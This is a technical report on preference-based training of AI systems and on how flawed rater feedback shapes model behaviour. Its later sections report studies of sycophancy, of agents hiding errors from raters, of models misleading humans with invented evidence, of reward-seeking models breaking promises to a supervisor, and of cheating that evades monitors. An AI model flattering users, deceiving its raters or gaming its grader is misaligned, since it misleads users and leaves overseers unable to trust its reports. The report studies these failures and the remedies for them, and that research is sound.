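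An example adapted from Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, shows the effect. A risky action pays 10 with a probability of 10% and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.45. A safe action always pays 1. Suppose raters see one outcome of each and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The risky action wins

$$0.1\,\sigma(9)+0.9\,\sigma(-0.5)\approx 44\%$$

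of comparisons. With an even reference and $\beta=1$, DPO chooses it 44% of the time, whereas the true optimum chooses it 61% of the time. Two-stage RLHF can still find that optimum if its reward model scores the outcomes, because reinforcement learning then averages over the agent's good and bad luck.

Without a sensible reference policy, DPO has no useful baseline for its implicit reward, and the KL penalty loses most of its purpose. Developers can use a uniformly random policy as the reference, but the penalty then only pushes the trained policy towards randomness. With four possible moves, any deterministic policy has a KL divergence from the reference of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, per step, however good its moves are.

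### Two models of what raters judge

The usual model for segments applies the Bradley-Terry formula to summed reward. For segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} r_t-\sum_{\tau_2} r_t\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first, both without a KL penalty. Then

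$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

Suppose an agent earns −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and it starts five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the first segment ends three steps from the goal and the second ends seven steps from it. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

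The models can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a bad-value lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward but positive regret. The models are equivalent exactly when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. A chatbot's single reply to a prompt meets these conditions if the conversation ends there, so the distinction hardly matters in most of the experiments described so far.

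### What people did in the delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

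The study gave each model the true rewards and fitted only their scale. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. The regret model therefore fits better, but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The game had no random transitions, so the study can't show whether people would ignore luck.

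With small training sets, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward model. With large training sets, reward functions learned under either model always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than random driving.

That weakness has a theoretical explanation. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the summed-reward model's predictions for segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. If the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, the agent should avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always identify the right set of optimal policies under the regret model, but may not under the summed-reward model.

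### Mistaking advantage for reward

What happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the algorithm learns the optimal advantage function,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

This advantage is the negative of one step's regret. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In the goal example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

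Treating a perfectly learned advantage as reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the highest total available from any state is zero and an agent gets it by taking the best action every time. Learning can also be faster, because each action's score already reflects its long-term consequences.

Comparisons can't determine a constant added to all the learned values, and an error in that constant can change what an agent does in a multi-step task. If the learned values are 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The agent can then gain 1 point each time it steps away and back, so it never finishes. If the values are too low, an agent that ought to keep going may end the task early.

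Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the learned values over time with one that simply took the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every value. The two agents differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether a loop earned a positive total and whether the task should end.

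Taking the highest-valued action is therefore simpler and safer if raters judge by regret. A partial remedy that doesn't depend on this assumption is to include the time after a task ends, with zero reward, in the compared segments. This moves the highest value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

The result also suggests another way to interpret the reward models used to train chatbots. Developers usually train each reply as if it were a complete task, even when the conversation continues. This ignores everything that happens in later turns if the reward model's score is a reward. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes those consequences, so maximising it one reply at a time makes sense and requires no change to the training code.

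The interpretation matters when developers train on whole conversations. Suppose a reward model's scores average 2 per reply. A ten-reply conversation then totals 20 points and a three-reply conversation 6, although the raters' comparisons did not show that a reply scoring 2 was better than no reply. A policy trained on the total could learn to prolong conversations. Knox and colleagues did not test this on language models. A rater who sees one reply may also be unable to predict the rest of the conversation.

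### Training raters to fit the model

Developers could try to change how people judge to match the preference model, instead of changing the model to match people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways in the delivery game. They displayed each segment's summed reward or regret, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

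| Change | Target model | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
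| Reword the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity isn't practical, because it requires the true reward that training is supposed to discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They attribute the one worse reward function to the summed-reward model's trouble with constants. The results for teaching and rewording come from only nine or ten people per condition.

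In a version of the game with random transitions, they also tested a model based on how a segment changes expected reward, including changes due to luck. The question meant to encourage choices that fit this model, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices towards the regret model instead. A small change in wording can therefore influence raters in ways its designers didn't intend.

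The main objection to this approach is that it can hide a bad model. A rater who learns to judge only immediate outcomes may approve of a car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The data then fit the summed-reward model well and don't show that the rater would otherwise have objected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. They could check this because they had taught everyone the true reward, but developers normally can't.

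However, there may be no neutral question to ask instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training an AI system. Asking about decision quality is at least easier to defend than leaving each rater to guess what "better" means.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna and colleagues derived contrastive preference learning from the regret model in 2023. The method trains a policy directly on compared segments, so it avoids recalculating optimal values every time a reward estimate changes.

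The derivation resembles DPO's. With a KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $Q-V$, the regularised version of the advantage. If raters compare summed advantages, this log-ratio can go straight into the choice formula. With a uniformly random reference and segments of equal length, the reference cancels, leaving the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\tau_w}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\sum_{\tau_l}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

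where $\tau_w$ is the preferred segment and $\tau_l$ the rejected one. Start and end values no longer have to cancel, transitions can be random, and no pretrained policy is necessary. The method can use a fixed dataset, so it needs no new judgements during training. With unlimited comparisons from raters who fit the model exactly, the optimal policy minimises the loss.

All of this depends on raters judging decisions instead of results. In the example with the risky action, raters who judge decisions would choose it 61% of the time, however the gamble turned out, and the trained policy would match the optimum. If they judge the actual payoffs, the same loss produces a policy that takes the risky action 44% of the time, as DPO does. The coverage problem also remains, because the loss contains only actions that appear in the compared segments.

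### Asking which version of the policy is better

Zhang and Ying avoid both a reward model and DPO's formula for the optimal policy. Their zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) repeats these steps:

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new versions $N$ times each and pair up the runs.
3. Ask $M$ people which run in each pair is better.
4. Convert each pair's vote share into a reward difference, and average these differences over the pairs.
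5. Move the parameters along the random direction if the new version did better, or the opposite way if it did worse.

ComPO, described earlier, also uses random changes, but it checks them against existing comparisons instead of asking for new ones.

Step 4 makes ZPG work with random transitions. In the risky example, the log-odds of the vote are 9 in a tenth of the pairs and −0.5 in the rest, so they average 0.45, which is the true difference. Pooling all the votes first would give the misleading 44%. But log-odds of 9 mean that only about one person in 8,000 disagrees, so measuring them accurately takes a very large panel.

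ZPG assumes that the formula linking rewards to choices is known, though it needn't be Bradley-Terry. It also assumes that the policy's average reward changes smoothly with its parameters. ZPG would also work if people judged whole runs by regret, because a policy's average regret is exactly how far its average reward falls short of the best policy's.

Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG reaches a point where the squared gradient averages at most $\varepsilon$, using a number of human judgements of order

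$$\frac{d^8H^3}{\varepsilon^5}\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $H$ the number of steps per run. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by more than 250, so the bound has no practical use for large networks. The guarantee is also only local. At such a point small changes no longer help, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

They tested the method with simulated raters in a five-by-five grid where each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way.

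| Method | Average total reward (± 0.09) |
|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 |
| ZPG, changing only some parameters at a time | 1.91 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 |
| Offline DPO | −4.13 |

ZPG's lead over PPO is small, and each update used a million judgements (1,000 pairs with 1,000 judgements each). With 100 judgements per pair and a different choice model, ZPG still scored 2.02 to PPO's 1.63. Offline DPO's poor score may be due more to its bad reference policy and fixed data than to random transitions, since online DPO uses the same loss and scored close to PPO.

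### Exploring before anyone knows the reward

An agent with no sensible starting policy may never reach the states that raters need to see. Reward-agnostic data collection can address this by having the agent first explore widely without any reward, with raters comparing the results later. Zhang and Ying describe work by Zhan and colleagues that chooses exploratory behaviour to make those comparisons more informative for a reward model.

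Zhang and colleagues combine exploration with a method that has no reward model. Their algorithm starts at the last step of the task, finds the best action in every state there, and works backwards. The agent reaches the states it needs to test by exploring without a reward signal. Raters then compare batches of runs, because comparing single runs can favour the worse action. In the risky example, a rater who always picks the higher payoff would choose the risky action 10% of the time when comparing single runs, but 79% when comparing averages of 15 runs.

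The algorithm finds the exact optimal policy with any chosen probability below 100%. The number of runs it needs grows linearly with the number of states and cubically with the number of actions and the number of steps. That is much better than ZPG's bound, but it applies only to tasks with a limited set of states and actions. The analysis also assumes that raters can average a batch without error. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not much harder than comparing single runs if the batches are small, but they don't test it on people.

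### Offline results from 2026

Robotics researchers often have plenty of recorded movement but few human judgements. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first train a network on unlabelled recordings to predict which states each action leads to. The network can represent many tasks, each as a short list of numbers. They then use human comparisons of segments to find the task whose numbers best match the preferred segments, and adapt the network to that task with further training. The method uses no separate reward model, but it still assumes that raters judge segments by their summed reward.

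They tested it on simulated bodies. For each task, a program labelled 2,000 comparisons using the true rewards. The table gives average scores over four tasks for each body.

| Method | Cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier offline method | 313 | 631 |
| Same pretraining, with a reward model | 537 | 714 |
| Full method, without a reward model | 622 | 847 |

Most of the improvement on the cheetah came from pretraining, not from dropping the reward model. Dropping the reward model accounted for more of the gain on the four-legged robot. Its scores fell by only about 10% when Yang and colleagues cut the comparisons from 2,000 to 200. But in a navigation test, the method scored 6 on a goal that the recordings rarely reached, compared with 927 on its best goal.

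They also used human judgements of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The new method outscored an earlier direct method on one dataset (89 to 75) but scored lower on a smaller one (70 to 76), which suggests that its advantage depends on having enough recordings for pretraining.

If a robot already has a competent policy, DPO becomes usable again. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) fine-tune diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action over several steps. They treat all these refinements as one action and add up their log-ratios. Following the regret model, they assume raters compare advantages. They also assume each step of a preferred run is probably better than the matching step of the rejected run, although a good run can contain mistakes.

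In one study, researchers tried to make simulated robot arms favour one of several ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left. The preferred behaviour rose from 20% to 88% of runs in the obstacle task, but only from 23% to 38% when the arm had to sort blocks in a certain order. The preference labels came from sorting recorded runs by behaviour, so the results don't show how well the method handles real human judgements.

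The reference policy mattered in these experiments much as it does for language models. With $\beta=1$, the arm kept its earlier behaviour. With a very small $\beta$, its movements became jerky and it hit obstacles. A value of 0.1 worked best.

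## What goes wrong under every method when the feedback itself is mistaken?

Most of the failures described so far came from fitting errors, where a method mispredicts what raters would choose because the comparisons were too few, covered the wrong responses or left heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. In a rater error, the raters consistently choose a response they would reject if they knew more, such as a confident falsehood or a program with a hidden bug. Disagreement between people who want different things is a separate problem. Collecting more comparisons reduces fitting errors, but it trains the model to reproduce rater errors more accurately.

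### How much training amplifies a mistaken preference

Let $g(x,y)$ measure some trait of a response. It could be 1 if the response endorses a user's false claim and 0 otherwise. Because the RLHF optimum reweights the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$, the trait's average under it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

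Subtracting the trait's average under the reference leaves a covariance in the numerator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result, though its β is the reciprocal of the one here. In this report's first example, let $g$ be 1 for the third response, C, and 0 for the other two. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ at $\beta=1$ is 3.60. Its covariance with $g$ is $0.1\times e^3-0.1\times 3.60=1.65$. Dividing by 3.60 gives 0.46, so C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.56, as before.

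For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

where $p$ is the reference's rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with and without the trait. A small bias therefore matters a lot when the reference is unsure. Suppose it endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose the endorsement over a correction 62% of the time, a reward lead of 0.5. The optimal policy endorses the claim 29% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 97% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

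The direction of the change can also depend on $\beta$. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of endorsements score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 3. If the reference policy endorses the claim half the time, the optimal policy endorses it 45% of the time at $\beta=2$ but 85% of the time at $\beta=0.5$. Endorsements score lower on average, but a weaker KL penalty gives more weight to the highest-scoring ones. A developer who checks a lightly trained policy could therefore see endorsements declining and wrongly expect further training to reduce them more.

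### Why changing the method doesn't remove the mistake

The same formula applies to exact DPO wherever it shares RLHF's optimum. Dropping the reward model removes one source of fitting errors, but the policy still learns to reproduce the raters' choices.

NLHF's win rates come from the same raters too. Suppose 70% of raters choose an endorsement over a correction, and the reference endorses the claim 20% of the time. With only these two responses, the optimal policies endorse it this often:

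| Penalty | RLHF or DPO | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 37% | 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 65% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

In every row, NLHF moves the policy towards the majority's mistake. It moves the policy less at the same β because its win rates are bounded, but the shift towards corrections would be just as small if raters preferred them.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between a response that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours endorsement on average exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing response in these comparisons are positive.

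Endorsements can win more than half of their comparisons with corrections without making a weakly optimised policy more sycophantic. If they win 60% of the time against nine tenths of corrections but only 1% of the time against the rest, they win 54% overall. Their average log-odds are still slightly negative, because the very low win rate against a tenth of corrections outweighs the small advantage against the others, so the policy would become less sycophantic.

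Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score responses that endorse a user's mistake higher than responses that correct it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 responses of each kind per question. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

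A reward model then picked the best of several ordinary responses. Sampling more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned starting point, even though corrections scored higher on most prompts. The overall effect therefore depends on the size of the score gap between endorsement and correction on each prompt and on the starting policy's uncertainty, as well as on how many prompts favour endorsement.

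These tests examined reward models but not the labels used to train them. The evidence about human raters comes mainly from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception.

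Sycophancy can also grow when the reward is correct. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four options, a random guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model weak at arithmetic earns more reward by following suggestions that are right half the time.

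They tracked the change with a step-by-step version of the covariance formula. If $\omega$ is a response's new probability divided by its old one, a single update changes the trait's average by $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,g)$, taken under the old policy. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how traits spread under natural selection. The equation holds for any update that leaves the trait's definition unchanged, so its accuracy in the experiment confirms the measurements but doesn't explain why trusting suggestions helped. A larger model that could do the arithmetic might not have needed the suggestions.

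### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. In its early assessment, several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed together. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings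 contributed. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said only that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores flattery 1 point below a frank answer, while user ratings score it 2 points above. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery scores 0.4 points lower than the frank answer. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that flatters 20% of the time, the optimal policy flatters less than 1% of the time at the 20% weighting and 65% of the time at the 40% weighting.

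OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, so user approval shaped the decision to release as well as the training.

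### Raters who cannot see everything

Raters can also be wrong even if they don't prefer flattery. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues model raters who see only part of what an agent does, form a belief about the rest, and judge the agent's behaviour by the value they expect it to have. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log.

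In a simplified version with invented numbers, an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1, failure −5 and doing nothing 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, and so values the empty log at −0.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
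| Installs, leaving errors visible | −2 | −2 |
| Installs, hiding errors | −2 | 0.25 |

An agent trained on enough of these judgements learns to install the software and hide the errors. The raters suspect this can happen but underestimate how likely it is.

Lang and colleagues prove that if maximising the value apparent to raters gives a worse policy than the true optimum, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value equals true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate, so a policy that is worse than the optimum but looks at least as good must be overestimated more, underestimated less or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better by making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, as when an agent wastes effort displaying work the rater would otherwise undervalue.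 The argument applies to any method that successfully maximises apparent value, with or without a reward model.

Developers who know exactly what raters see and believe can sometimes infer the true value from the feedback, but Lang and colleagues show that in other cases it remains ambiguous. The problem is worse without that knowledge. If failures only ever appear as empty logs, a score of −0.5 for an empty log could mean that raters think there is a 10% chance of a failure worth −5 or a 50% chance of one worth −1.

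### Raters who cannot check enough

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested what happens when raters can see a response but have too little time to check it. They trained models to answer questions about long passages (the QuALITY dataset) and to solve programming problems (APPS). People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known solutions.

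RLHF made the answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Without being asked to mislead, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought of.

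As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the explanations, so people often said they were unsure. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused the misleading answers. A developer who chose between the two rewards by human approval could easily have picked the imperfect one.

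The 2024 models were much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but later work suggests that the basic problem persists. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports experiments in four games with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the model evaluate itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning often found and exploited the loopholes without being told to.

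### Does a live scorer add a further risk?

RLHF and online DPO score the policy's own responses, so the policy can learn to exploit scoring errors that appear nowhere in the original comparisons. Offline DPO trains on fixed comparisons and can't find new errors this way, but it can still learn to flatter if raters preferred flattering responses in the data. New human labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, but the policy can then learn to produce responses whose flaws the raters miss.

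More worryingly, the policy may learn to infer what its scorer rewards and do that, regardless of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended whenever the scorer rewards the intended behaviour.

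Their test therefore separates what the grader rewards from what users or developers want. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users or developers who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the two copies' code differed in the direction the grader favoured, the more reward-seeking the model was. Changing only the documents about the grader would not have separated the two, since a model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing as the grader.

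They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The preference for the grader tended to grow during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

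| Checkpoint | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader. The 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one test of coding style, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

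A different experiment suggests that such behaviour can stay confined to graded tasks. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but it could be persuaded to help when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

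The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because a habit such as always writing tests helps with only some tasks, while working out what the scorer rewards helps with nearly all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

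Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues compare RLHF with DPO. The o3 run also trained for capabilities, so it isn't direct evidence about reward models fitted to human preferences. Offline training is plausibly safer here, because the policy can't experiment on a scorer. But pretraining already gives a model a lot of information about what raters like, and if guessing their tastes predicts the comparisons better than trying to be correct does, DPO will reinforce that too.

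### Better-informed feedback

If raters choose wrongly because they lack information, the most direct remedy is to give it to them. In the installation example, a full log would replace the −0.5 based on suspicion with a −5, and hiding errors would no longer be rewarded. Models can also help raters check answers. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But this help depends on the critic being reliable, and a critic trained to win raters' approval has the same incentive to persuade as the model it criticises. More information also won't help when raters can see that an answer is flattering and prefer it anyway.

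For a known bias, developers can correct the reward instead of the raters. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from responses that endorse a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing the trait on a prompt is

$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a few charming endorsements, that is 0.86 points at $\beta=0.5$, even though endorsements already score 0.7 points lower on average. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the result is the closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence. It doesn't reduce sycophancy below the reference's level, however. It also needs a detector that can tell when the user is wrong and the response agrees, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when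 a reward model picked the best of several responses, but Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version.

They also see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on another model's judgement, since such feedback need not inherit the raters' biases. Written criteria at least specify what the judge should value. A rater asked only which answer they prefer may reward charm, which is less likely when the question is whether the answer corrects the user's mistake. But the judge still has to recognise the mistake, and an AI judge may share the policy's errors or have learned its standards from the same biased comparisons.

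The policy can also learn to exploit an AI judge. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat undetectably. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, but only in small models with simple monitors.

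Two other studies from 2026 train the desired behaviour more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations. The Decoder, in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, reports that scores improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including ones for sycophancy and deception. The model also resisted harmful prompts better. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeking model would also do well on many of these benchmarks, so it would be worth running Højmark and colleagues' test on the trained model.

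Li and colleagues instead trained models on documents explaining the values behind a written specification before showing them examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where an AI agent faces shutdown, this reduced Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7%, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* (2026). Training on explained values also generalised better than training on bare lists of rules, which models sometimes reinterpreted to justify harm. The researchers have not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, where a mistaken scorer would do the most damage.
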